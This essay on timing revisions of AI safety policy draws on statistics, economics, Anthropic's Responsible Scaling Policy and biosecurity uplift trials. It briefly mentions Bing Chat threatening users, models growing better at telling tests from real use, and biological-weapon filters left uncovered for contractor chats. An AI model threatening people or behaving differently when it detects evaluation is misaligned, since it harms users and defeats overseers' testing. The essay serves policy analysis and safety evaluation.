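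### Waiting to save money and waiting to be sure

Revising a policy takes time and effort, so even a policy-maker with perfect information would leave small gaps between the current policy and the best one. Errors in the evidence are a separate reason to wait, even when a gap looks large, because the next result may show that it is small. Easier approval would make it worth revising for smaller gaps, but policy-makers would still need better tests to reach certainty sooner.

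In the earlier example, the best half-width was 1 and the policy-maker revised about once a year. Suppose they now get one test result a month, with a typical error of 1. Even when the true gap is zero, 32% of the results will fall outside the band. Someone who acted on each of those results would move a good policy to the wrong place about every three months.

The policy-maker does better to keep a running estimate of the gap and move it part of the way toward each new result. Engineers call this a Kalman filter. With these numbers, the best step is a quarter of the difference between the estimate and the result, so if the estimate is 0.2 and the latest test shows 1.0, the new estimate is 0.4. The policy-maker then applies the band to the estimate. Noise doesn't widen the band, because over a year the estimate moves about as much as the gap itself.

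Noise still leaves the estimate with an average squared error of about 0.29, which raises the annual loss from 0.33 with perfect information to about 0.62. The estimate also lags behind the gap. If the gap suddenly jumps by 1, the estimate reflects, on average, a quarter of the jump after one month and about two thirds after four.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026, it wrote that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological weapons. The models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

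The Risk Report that Anthropic published the same month contains the test results. Some came from older models because the company had not repeated every test on its newest one, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Model | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Opus 4 | 2.53 times the score of people with only the internet | Threshold of 2.8 times |
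| Long virology task done by the model | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | Threshold of 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Human experts, 22.1% |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | Opus 4 | Substantially more risk at some stages | Critical errors remained |

The first result shows that a threshold helps little when the measurement is rough. People using Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, compared with 25% for the control group. Taken at face value, that margin puts the ratio of the two scores between 2.0 and 3.0, a range that includes the threshold of 2.8. Every plan also contained critical failures.

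Anthropic gave three reasons for its "significant uncertainty" about the real danger: it doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and testers have to use harmless tasks that only resemble the dangerous ones. The company still kept its ASL-3 protections on these models, which the existing policy allowed without proof that the models had crossed the threshold.

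The ambiguity still contributed to a revision. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But it found that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed one, and its own doubts made the case for action too weak. It listed this among its reasons for restructuring the policy in version 3.0.

### What the laboratory trial could settle

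Anthropic didn't name the trial it had supported, but it was probably the one described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund that trial, and the researchers thank Anthropic staff for help with the design. AI models were already scoring well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by one of the trial's researchers (2026). But nobody knew whether novices could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

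The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

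The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

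After seeing these results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered novices' success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

The trial was inconclusive mostly because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By their planning formula, a trial would need about 700 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

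The models also changed during the trial. Participants could use OpenAI's GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. When the paper appeared on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6. A trial of 700 people would probably have taken longer to organize and been even less informative about current models.

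Even so, an inconclusive trial can be useful. The upper limit of 2.62 makes a fivefold or tenfold effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices like these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Policy-makers need to know whether the effect is large enough to call for a different rule, and a study can help them judge that even if it doesn't show that the effect differs from zero.

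Computer-based tests are quicker and give much clearer results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as a 4.16-fold improvement, apparently comparing odds instead of percentages. Participants answered questions and wrote code, so the result is strong evidence about those tasks but not about laboratory work. Policy-makers who want evidence soon may have to rely on tests like this, even though they address an easier question.

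Later work has not resolved the ambiguity. In September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported a small trial of whether its new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a competing model did. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection used it as one input in assessing the risk of releasing the model and was only beginning its laboratory trials. Earlier laboratory studies were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten.

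Incidents are a third kind of evidence, and they can be discovered very late. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors' conversations with its models had bypassed its biological weapons filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had introduced the filters in May 2025, so the error must have been happening in February 2026, when it rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low". The August report retroactively changed that rating to "low", according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). More model testing in February would not have uncovered the error, because the fault was in the filters' coverage.

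### How long to wait for a signal

Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how soon an observer can conclude that something has changed. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a rule for inspecting factory output. The inspector keeps a running score. A measurement raises the score if it would be more likely after a change than before one, and lowers it otherwise. The inspector raises the alarm when the score reaches a set level. The score never falls below zero, so a long period without change doesn't delay the alarm when a change does occur.

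Albert Shiryaev solved a related problem in 1963, in which the observer starts with odds on when the change will happen and raises the alarm once it has become probable enough. In 1971, Gary Lorden measured each rule by its average delay in the worst case. He proved that when false alarms are rare, no rule does appreciably better than Page's. The delay is then roughly

$$\frac{\log A}{I},$$

where $A$ is the average number of observations between false alarms, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $I$ is the information in each observation. If the change shifts the average result by $\delta$ times the typical error, and the errors follow a bell curve, then $I = \delta^2/2$.

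For a shift as large as the typical error, $I$ is 0.5. An observer who tolerates one false alarm per 100 observations then needs about $4.6/0.5 \approx 9$ observations to notice the change, while one who tolerates only one per 1,000 needs about $6.9/0.5 \approx 14$.

| Shift, relative to typical error | Delay at one false alarm per 100 | Delay at one per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 37 observations | 55 |
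| Equal | 9 | 14 |
| Twice as large | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Three times as large | 1.0 | 1.5 |

These are approximations, and Page's rule needs somewhat fewer observations in practice. For a shift equal to the typical error, it needs about 6 instead of 9, and 10 instead of 14.

Being stricter about false alarms adds little delay. In the formula, making them ten times rarer adds fewer than five observations when the shift equals the test's typical error. Halving that error helps much more, because it cuts the delay to a quarter. A developer that wants to be both quick and careful should therefore improve its tests before it argues about the standard of proof.

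The right standard depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a change comes once every $N$ observations on average, a false alarm costs $W$, and each observation period of delay costs $D$. The average cost per observation is then about

$$\frac{W}{A} + \frac{D\log A}{NI},$$

which is lowest when $A = WNI/D$. If a developer tests weekly, the best policy shifts about every 100 weeks, and a needless revision costs as much as 20 weeks under an outdated rule, then $A$ should be $20 \times 100 \times 0.5 = 1{,}000$. The developer would wait about 14 weeks. If the outdated rule did ten times as much harm, $A$ would fall to 100 and the wait to about 9 weeks. Higher stakes justify acting sooner, but with a test this noisy they don't shorten the wait very much.

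The delay is measured in observations, so its length in time depends on how often they arrive. Nine weekly tests take about two months, but nine quarterly assessments take more than two years. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system for continually monitoring the risk of an AI system in use, with formal results on false alarms and delays. Such a monitor can use data from every interaction, but a policy-maker who wants to know whether novices can build a weapon may get only one good trial a year.

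More observations also help only if they bear on the right question. Suppose a quick biology test is so easy that a model passes it whether or not it could guide a novice through the laboratory work. The information $I$ is then close to zero, and running the test a thousand times would reveal almost nothing. Anthropic's quick tests had nearly become this easy. Repetition also doesn't remove an error that every test shares. If testers never get a model's best work, their results will agree but all be too low.

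### Updating under a budget for harmful changes

Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, study the danger of replacing a good policy with a worse one. Their policies are rules for making decisions, such as which patients should receive a drug. A computer learns new versions as data accumulate. Each should be better on average because it draws on data from more patients, but any particular version can still be worse than the one in use, because the latest data may be misleading by chance.

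The organization chooses its update dates before it has seen the new versions. Medical device makers face a similar task when they ask the FDA, the American drug regulator, to approve a plan for future software changes. Zhou and colleagues look for the dates that give the best average performance, subject to a limit on the expected number of harmful updates. A limit of 0.1, for example, allows on average one harmful update for every ten runs of the whole schedule.

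Waiting makes an update safer because improvement accumulates faster than noise. Suppose the versions improve by $\mu$ per period on average, with volatility $\sigma$. After $h$ periods, the expected improvement is $\mu h$, while the typical random movement is only $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. The probability that the newest version is worse than the one in use is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt{h}}{\sigma}\right),$$

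where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. When $\mu$ equals $\sigma$, this is 16% after one period, 2.3% after four and 0.13% after nine.

Zhou and colleagues prove that over a long horizon of $T$ periods, with a limit of $\epsilon$ harmful updates, the best wait is roughly

$$h = \frac{\log(T/\epsilon)}{\mu^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Like the delay in detecting a change, the wait is a logarithm that reflects caution, divided by a measure of information. It is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, $\mu/\sigma$, so halving the ratio quadruples the wait. The limit on harmful updates affects the wait much less because it appears only inside the logarithm.

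The leading formula overstates the wait over short horizons, and the paper gives a correction. For 100 periods with $\mu = \sigma$ and evenly spaced updates, solving the constraint directly gives a wait of about 6 periods for a limit of 0.1 harmful updates. Making the limit ten times stricter raises the wait to about 10 periods. Keeping the limit at 0.1 but halving the signal-to-noise ratio raises it to about 18. This is less than four times as long because there are fewer updates, so each can use a larger share of the limit.

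The researchers tested their method on simulated data and on records from the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, the blood thinner heparin, both and neither in about 19,000 patients. Each simulation produced 60 candidate policies. In the simulations with the clearest improvement, and with a limit of 0.01 harmful updates, their schedule kept 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for the best schedule with equal intervals.

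A simpler method, which allows the same risk for every update, came within 6 percentage points of the paper's method in all the experiments. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the intervals between updates vary. When improvement was clear, the best schedule had its first update about a fifth of the way through and most of the others before the halfway point. When the data were noisy, the first update came between 39% and 75% of the way through. Under the strictest limits, the schedule had no updates.

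AI safety policy resembles this problem only in part, mainly because the problem assumes that newer candidates are better on average. That assumption is reasonable for a computer learning about a fixed population of patients, since each new record adds information about the same question. Drafters of a safety policy also get more evidence over time, but they face pressure from competitors, investors and deadlines. Stelling and colleagues concluded that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some of their commitments without clear justification. If revisions make a policy worse on average, $\mu$ is negative, and waiting longer makes the next revision more likely to do harm.

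A safety policy loses value when AI models gain abilities its drafters did not foresee, but in the formula a policy keeps its value until the organization replaces it. Waiting is therefore more harmful than the formula implies, and a competent revision is more likely to improve on the old policy.

The method also needs a score for every policy. Researchers can estimate how many stroke patients would survive under each treatment rule, but they have no comparable record of catastrophes under different safety policies. And the limit counts harmful updates regardless of size, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A badly worded footnote would count as much toward the limit as the removal of a vital safeguard.

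Noisier evidence can justify a longer wait before a revision. A correction to unclear wording is almost certain to be an improvement, so there is little reason to wait for more evidence. A new capability threshold based on one small trial is much more likely to reflect noise. A developer could reasonably publish the correction within weeks and test a draft of the threshold for months.

### The cost of looking

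Better evidence takes time and staff. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment of its models at least every three months. The company found that this schedule made its teams put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Version 2.0, in October 2024, instead required an assessment once a model had accumulated six months' worth of improvements made after its initial training, or whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, had grown fourfold.

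Detection theory gives a way to judge this trade-off. An observation's information is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error, so one assessment every six months is as informative as two if the extra time reduces the typical error by 29%. If the old schedule had left teams repeating tests that models already passed, the improvement could easily have been larger. However, a model can gain a dangerous ability just after an assessment and go unexamined for six months instead of three. The fourfold compute rule guards against this when the ability comes from a much larger training run, but not when it comes from a new technique that needs little extra compute.

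Anthropic also limits its most expensive tests. In February 2026 it was running trials with human participants only on models below the frontier, where it needed to decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3 protections. A model at least as capable as Opus 4 received ASL-3 protections without such a trial. That is sensible for choosing safeguards, since the result would not change the decision, but it leaves the company with less evidence for judging whether the threshold itself is in the right place.

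In a 2011 paper, the economists Fernando Alvarez, Francesco Lippi and Luigi Paciello studied how a company should set its price when it must pay both to find out the best price and to change its current one. If only changing the price costs money, the company watches constantly and changes it when the gap between the current and best price reaches a certain size. If only finding out the best price costs money, the company reviews its price at intervals and corrects it every time. If both cost money, it reviews at chosen dates and changes the price only if the review reveals a large enough gap.

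The same approach works in the policy example, where a revision costs 1/6. Suppose each review costs a tenth as much and reveals the gap exactly. If reviews are evenly spaced, the policy-maker does best to hold one about every three months and revise when the gap exceeds roughly 0.7. About one review in four then leads to a revision. The total cost is about 0.45 a year. It would be 0.33 if reviews were free, and 0.61 if the policy-maker revised at every review and spaced the reviews as well as possible for that rule.

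Reviews without revisions are therefore a normal part of a good policy, which is another reason for developers to publish them.

Anthropic's current rules for Risk Reports combine a schedule with triggers. The company must publish a report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed. If Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The triggers limit how long an unexpected jump can go unexamined, and the regular reports cover gradual changes that no single release would reveal. These rules require Anthropic to reassess risk, but not to reconsider the RSP's text.

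Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello also found that the company should review again sooner if its last review found a gap close to the edge of the band, because a small further movement would call for a change. It can wait longer if it found almost no gap. Anthropic's range of three to six months allows this. METR's figure of 1.97 for the acceleration of AI research was close to the threshold of two, which was a reason to choose the short end of the range. Anthropic disclosed that it considered the threshold met less than three months after its August report.

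## Whether to tighten quickly and loosen slowly

So far the band model has treated a policy that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. Many people who worry about AI catastrophes would reject that. They think a policy-maker should tighten a policy quickly and loosen it slowly, for roughly these reasons:

1. A policy that is too lax can allow a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
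2. A policy that is too strict mostly delays useful products, and the delay ends when the policy-maker loosens it.
3. A gap on the lax side therefore does more expected harm than an equal gap on the strict side.
4. A revision costs about the same in either direction.
5. The policy-maker should therefore tighten at a smaller gap than the one at which it loosens.

Few people dispute that some harms from AI, such as a pandemic, would be permanent.

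The claim that strictness only causes delay is weaker, because delay can do permanent harm. A patient who dies waiting for a medicine is not helped when the rule is loosened later. Strictness can also add to the danger by letting less careful developers take the lead or by keeping staff busy with a badly chosen safeguard.

Comparing the harms also requires their probabilities. Suppose a lax policy adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. If a strict policy held back $200 million of benefits a year, strictness would be the costlier mistake. The argument works only for dangers that are likely and severe enough to outweigh the cost of the safeguards.

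### The asymmetric band

Suppose the argument does hold, and a gap on the lax side does 16 times as much harm as an equal gap on the strict side. As in the earlier example, a revision costs $F = 1/6$, the volatility is 1, and each revision returns the gap to zero. The policy-maker tightens when the gap reaches $a$ and loosens when it reaches $-b$. The gap takes $ab$ years on average to reach one edge or the other, and the yearly cost is

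$$\frac{F}{ab} + \frac{16a^3 + b^3}{6(a+b)}.$$

The yearly loss is lowest, at 0.63, when $a$ is about 0.43 and $b$ is about 1.22. The policy-maker should therefore tighten when the policy is too lax by 0.43, but loosen only when it is too strict by 1.22. The best band with equal edges has a yearly loss of 0.97.

The edges would be at 0.5 if gaps on both sides did the greater harm, and at 1 if both did the lesser harm. The tightening edge is closer than 0.5 because tightening is more worthwhile when the gap may drift next toward the less harmful side. The loosening edge is farther out than 1 because loosening puts the policy back next to the more harmful side.

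| Harm of being too lax, relative to too strict | Tighten at | Loosen at | Average time between revisions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 months | 0.33 |
| 4 times | 0.65 | 1.10 | 8.6 months | 0.46 |
| 16 times | 0.43 | 1.22 | 6.4 months | 0.63 |
| 100 times | 0.26 | 1.41 | 4.4 months | 0.91 |

Nobody knows the right ratio, but changing it moves the edges little. If one person sets it at 16 and another at 100, they disagree about the stakes by a factor of six, yet their tightening edges differ by only 0.17.

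The rule doesn't make the policy steadily stricter. With a ratio of 16, about three in four revisions tighten the policy, but each loosening is nearly three times as large as each tightening, so the two balance out.

### Stopping short of the evidence

The policy-maker can do better still by choosing where to set the policy after a revision. With a ratio of 16, the best reset point is a gap of about −0.26, a policy somewhat stricter than the evidence recommends. The edges move to 0.41 and 1.15, and the yearly cost falls by 11%, to 0.56.

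A small margin of extra strictness does little harm, because harm grows with the square of the gap, and it keeps the policy away from the lax side, where a gap of the same size would do 16 times as much harm. The margin applies in both directions, so a policy-maker who tightens goes 0.26 past the evidence, and one who loosens stops 0.26 short of it.

The margin should be larger when the evidence is noisier. With monthly tests as rough as those in the earlier example, the policy-maker's estimate of the gap is typically off by about 0.54. Even if revisions had no downside, the best policy would be about 0.58 stricter than the estimate. Reducing the error shrinks this margin proportionally, so a developer that finds its policy too strict has a good reason to pay for better tests.

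Some developers already tend to tighten safeguards before a danger is proven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional protections because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Which step is irreversible

Real options theory, a branch of economics, seems to support the opposite approach. It treats the chance to act later as valuable in itself, like a financial option, which is the right to buy something later at a set price. Someone who takes a step that can't be undone gives up the chance to learn more first.

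In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this reasoning to the development of wild land. People can't restore a developed valley if they later discover that they valued it more in its natural state, so a government should want more than a small expected profit before it allows building. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derived a formula for the value of the option to wait and found in simulations that it could be large. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory for companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, arguing that a company that builds a factory as soon as the expected benefits exceed the cost is usually building too early.

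In these examples, waiting protects the valley and the company's money. With a safety policy, waiting to adopt a rule saves the cost of the rule but exposes people to the danger. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, compared two kinds of irreversibility. If a rule makes power stations install filters, the owners can't get that money back, which favors waiting, but if pollution stays in the environment for decades, that favors acting now.

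In the simplest version of the model, which appeared in a journal in 2000, a government can pay once to end emissions for good. The yearly damage from each ton of pollutant moves at random, with volatility $\sigma$ and no trend. Let $k$ be the cost of permanently cutting emissions by one ton a year, $r$ the discount rate, and $\delta$ the fraction of the pollutant that disappears each year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have the government act when the damage per ton reaches $kr(r+\delta)$. Allowing for the value of waiting raises this trigger to

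$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma - 1}\,kr(r+\delta), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}.$$

In Pindyck's example, $k$ is $6,667, $r$ is 4%, $\delta$ is 2% and the volatility $\sigma$ is 20%. These values give an ordinary trigger of $16 per ton and a $\gamma$ of 2, so uncertainty raises the trigger to $32. A government facing damage of $20 per ton should therefore wait, even though the expected benefits of acting already exceed the costs. If the volatility were 40%, it should wait until the damage reached almost $60.

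In this model, permanent damage justifies acting sooner, but it doesn't cancel the value of waiting. If the pollutant never decayed, the trigger would be about $21, still twice what ordinary analysis would give in that case. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later corrected the paper's solution for damage that grows with the square of the pollution, but confirmed the linear version used here.

Waiting does well because adopting the rule commits the government to all of the rule's future costs, while waiting one more day adds only one day's emissions. Pindyck acknowledged that treating every cost of a policy as unrecoverable may be extreme.

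With AI, the looser policy is often the one that allows an irreversible step. A developer that holds back a model's weights today can publish them next month, but it can't take them back once they are published. In such cases, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports the stricter policy.

A small example shows what decides the matter. Suppose a safeguard costs $K$ to build, which nobody can recover, and $c$ a year to run. The danger it guards against is real with probability $p$, and waiting a year would settle the question. If the danger is real, going without the safeguard for that year does permanent harm worth $L$ on average. Leaving aside discounting, acting now is better if

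$$pL > (1-p)K + c.$$

The left side is the expected harm during the wait, and the right side is the construction money the developer expects to waste if the danger isn't real, plus a year's running costs. If $K$ is $100 million, $c$ is $20 million and $p$ is 10%, the developer should act now when $L$ exceeds $1.1 billion.

For published weights, $L$ is large because it includes the harm people do with the model in every later year. $L$ is smaller for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards after a year and stop further misuse. $K$ is low for a short release delay because the developer can end it at any time, although a lost lead over competitors may be hard to regain.

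Security against state-backed attackers is a harder case. It is very expensive to build, but stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recovered. For rules on documenting low-risk software, the burden of the rule is probably the larger concern, and lawmakers lose little by waiting for good technical standards.

Waiting is also only worthwhile if it produces information. A policy-maker who knows no more after a year faces the same decision again and has gone a year without protection. The 2025 laboratory trial on novices and biology, for example, ended without a clear answer.

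### Waiting to make law

Parisi, Fon and Ghei, in *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004), treated a new law as an investment whose cost lawmakers can't recover if the law fails. Fagan and Khan list four conditions under which their model favors delay: the costs of lawmaking are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is growing, and its immediate benefits are small.

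Frontier AI fits these conditions only partly. Lawmakers can't recover the months they spend negotiating, and a rule for dangerous models may well become more valuable as the models improve. But uncertainty about AI may not be shrinking, since some important capabilities are getting harder to measure. A rule could also have large immediate benefits if a developer is about to release a dangerous model.

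Parisi, Fon and Ghei also considered lawmakers who learn by putting a law into force. This matters for AI because some evidence comes only from practice. For example, a developer can't find out how many legitimate requests a classifier blocks until customers use it. The case for delay is much weaker when policymakers would learn more by acting than by waiting.

Lawmakers can also act early with a less precise rule. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) shows that waiting is more valuable when the planned rule is more precise. A legislature could now require developers to keep a danger acceptably low, and it could specify the tests later. Until then, companies and courts would have to work out what the general rule means.

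### The ratchet objection

If a policy is easy to tighten but hard to loosen, any tightening may remain in place for years after it stops being useful. A sensible policy-maker who expects this will tighten later, and by less.

The model reproduces both effects. Suppose loosening costs 16 times as much as tightening, and the policy-maker is free to choose the reset point.

| | Loosening costs the same | Loosening costs 16 times as much |
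|---|---|---|
| Tighten at | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Loosen at | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Extra strictness after a revision | 0.26 | 0 |
| Cost per year | 0.56 | 1.33 |

The margin of extra protection disappears. Making a policy hard to loosen, in order to keep it strict, may therefore make it less strict from the start.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, had worked on the original idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and had expected the first version to change. Many people instead saw any loosening as dishonorable. When Anthropic published version 3.0, he wrote that if he had seen revisions that way, he would have pushed for a "very different (and far less ambitious) initial design."

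Karnofsky also said that Anthropic's old policy put pressure on its risk assessments. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have required the company to pause alone, so its staff had a strong reason to find that the model hadn't. He had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think they had made any unreasonable calls. A strict response to a threshold can therefore make people slower to conclude that a model has reached it.

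This account comes from one influential drafter, who was defending a loosening he had promoted for a year. Elsewhere, loosening has looked easy. The Digital Omnibus, version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP and xAI's final framework all relaxed rules that had become demanding or were about to, so fear of being stuck with a strict rule would have been misplaced in those cases.

Rising capabilities weaken the objection too. If the best policy becomes stricter by one unit a year, a policy that is one unit too strict now will be right in a year without revision. But waiting doesn't fix a policy that attaches the wrong safeguards to an ability, as Anthropic's first threshold for autonomous replication did.

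Under the asymmetric band, the policy-maker waits for a larger gap before loosening than before tightening. Once the gap is that large, a slow or expensive process only makes the outcome worse. "Loosen slowly" is therefore good advice only if it means loosening rarely, rather than taking a long time over each change.

### How much evidence to demand

Researchers and politicians have debated a similar question under the name "evidence-based AI policy." In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors wrote that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal policy." That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science."

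The main argument for a high standard is that a mistaken rule does harm and may be hard to remove. Some supporters also doubt that anyone can estimate the risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, nobody can justify the factor of 16 in the asymmetric model, or any other factor.

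Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence is skewed toward some risks, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. And a new kind of disaster leaves no record before it happens. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

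Critics of the 2024 article also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent years calling for more research while opposing action. They object that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation could affect. A general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. Such ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, though they don't make it wrong.

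Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

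They propose fifteen goals of this kind, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments.

Casper and colleagues say that requiring developers to register large models has a practically negligible downside. That is plausible if the rule covers a handful of frontier developers, but less plausible if it covers hundreds of thousands of companies.

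The two sides have since moved closer. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote that policy must also help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to generate it faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

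Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write that article, also led the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom requested after his veto. Published in June 2025, the report counted modeling and historical experience as evidence, along with harms already observed. It warned that inaction would have extremely serious consequences if the most worried experts were right. Its recommendations were mostly process rules, such as disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting.

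Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma." Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They make no policy recommendations, but they report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

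Process rules do well under the inequality for acting now or waiting because they cost little to build and run, and they make later decisions better informed. But a report on a dangerous model doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model, so process rules can't replace safeguards when the harm may come before the evidence.

A single standard of proof for all substantive rules makes little sense. In the same inequality, the probability that justifies acting now is $(K+c)/(K+L)$. For the $100 million safeguard with its $20 million running cost, that probability is about 11% if a year without protection would cause $1 billion in harm, and about 1% if it would cause $10 billion. Someone who demands strong proof in both cases is assuming that little permanent harm can happen while we wait for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because somebody has to judge whether the probability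 of harm is nearer 1% or one in a million, and present evidence may not be enough to decide.

### A jump across the whole band

The asymmetric band is about 1.65 units wide. If a new model opens a gap of that size overnight in a policy that was on target, the policy then does $16 \times 1.65^2$, or about 44, units of harm a year. Within a day and a half, a revision would prevent enough harm to outweigh the burden of making it. The exact position of the tightening edge no longer matters, because the gap is far beyond any edge the policy-maker would have chosen.

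The harm depends heavily on how long the revision takes. A one-month revision would allow harm of about 3.6, nearly six times the normal yearly loss of 0.63. An eight-month revision would allow 29, as much as the policy-maker would normally lose in 46 years.

When jumps are possible, reluctance to loosen offers protection with little downside, because a policy that is already too strict ends up less lax after a jump. If the policy had been 1.2 units too strict, just short of the point where it would be loosened, the same jump would leave it only 0.45 units too lax, and the rate of harm would be about 3 a year instead of 44. The policy-maker would then have to tighten a policy that it had been close to loosening the day before.

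Policy-makers who revise slowly need a larger margin of extra strictness. If we assume that jumps of 1.65 come once a decade on average and ignore the gap's everyday movements, a policy-maker who needs a month to respond should keep the policy about 0.2 stricter than the evidence recommends. One who needs eight months should keep it about 0.85 stricter. Legislatures therefore have a stronger case for setting strict rules in advance than companies that can change their policies in weeks, even though legislatures also find it harder to correct a rule that proves too strict.

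A policy-maker may also be unsure whether the jump happened. Suppose one surprising test result points to a gap of 1.65, and a second test in a month will settle the question. If the jump is real, waiting for the second test causes a loss of 3.6. If it isn't, tightening now causes a loss of 0.56 from two revisions and a month of needless strictness. Tightening immediately is better if the probability of a real jump is above 13%. If being too strict did as much harm as being too lax, the probability would have to be above 71%.

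That threshold is low only because the policy-maker can undo a mistaken tightening in a month. If undoing it took two years, the needless strictness would do far more harm, and the policy-maker should tighten at once only if the probability of a real jump were above 61%. A policy-maker who wants to respond quickly to weak evidence therefore also needs a quick way to loosen.

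## When changing a policy costs trust

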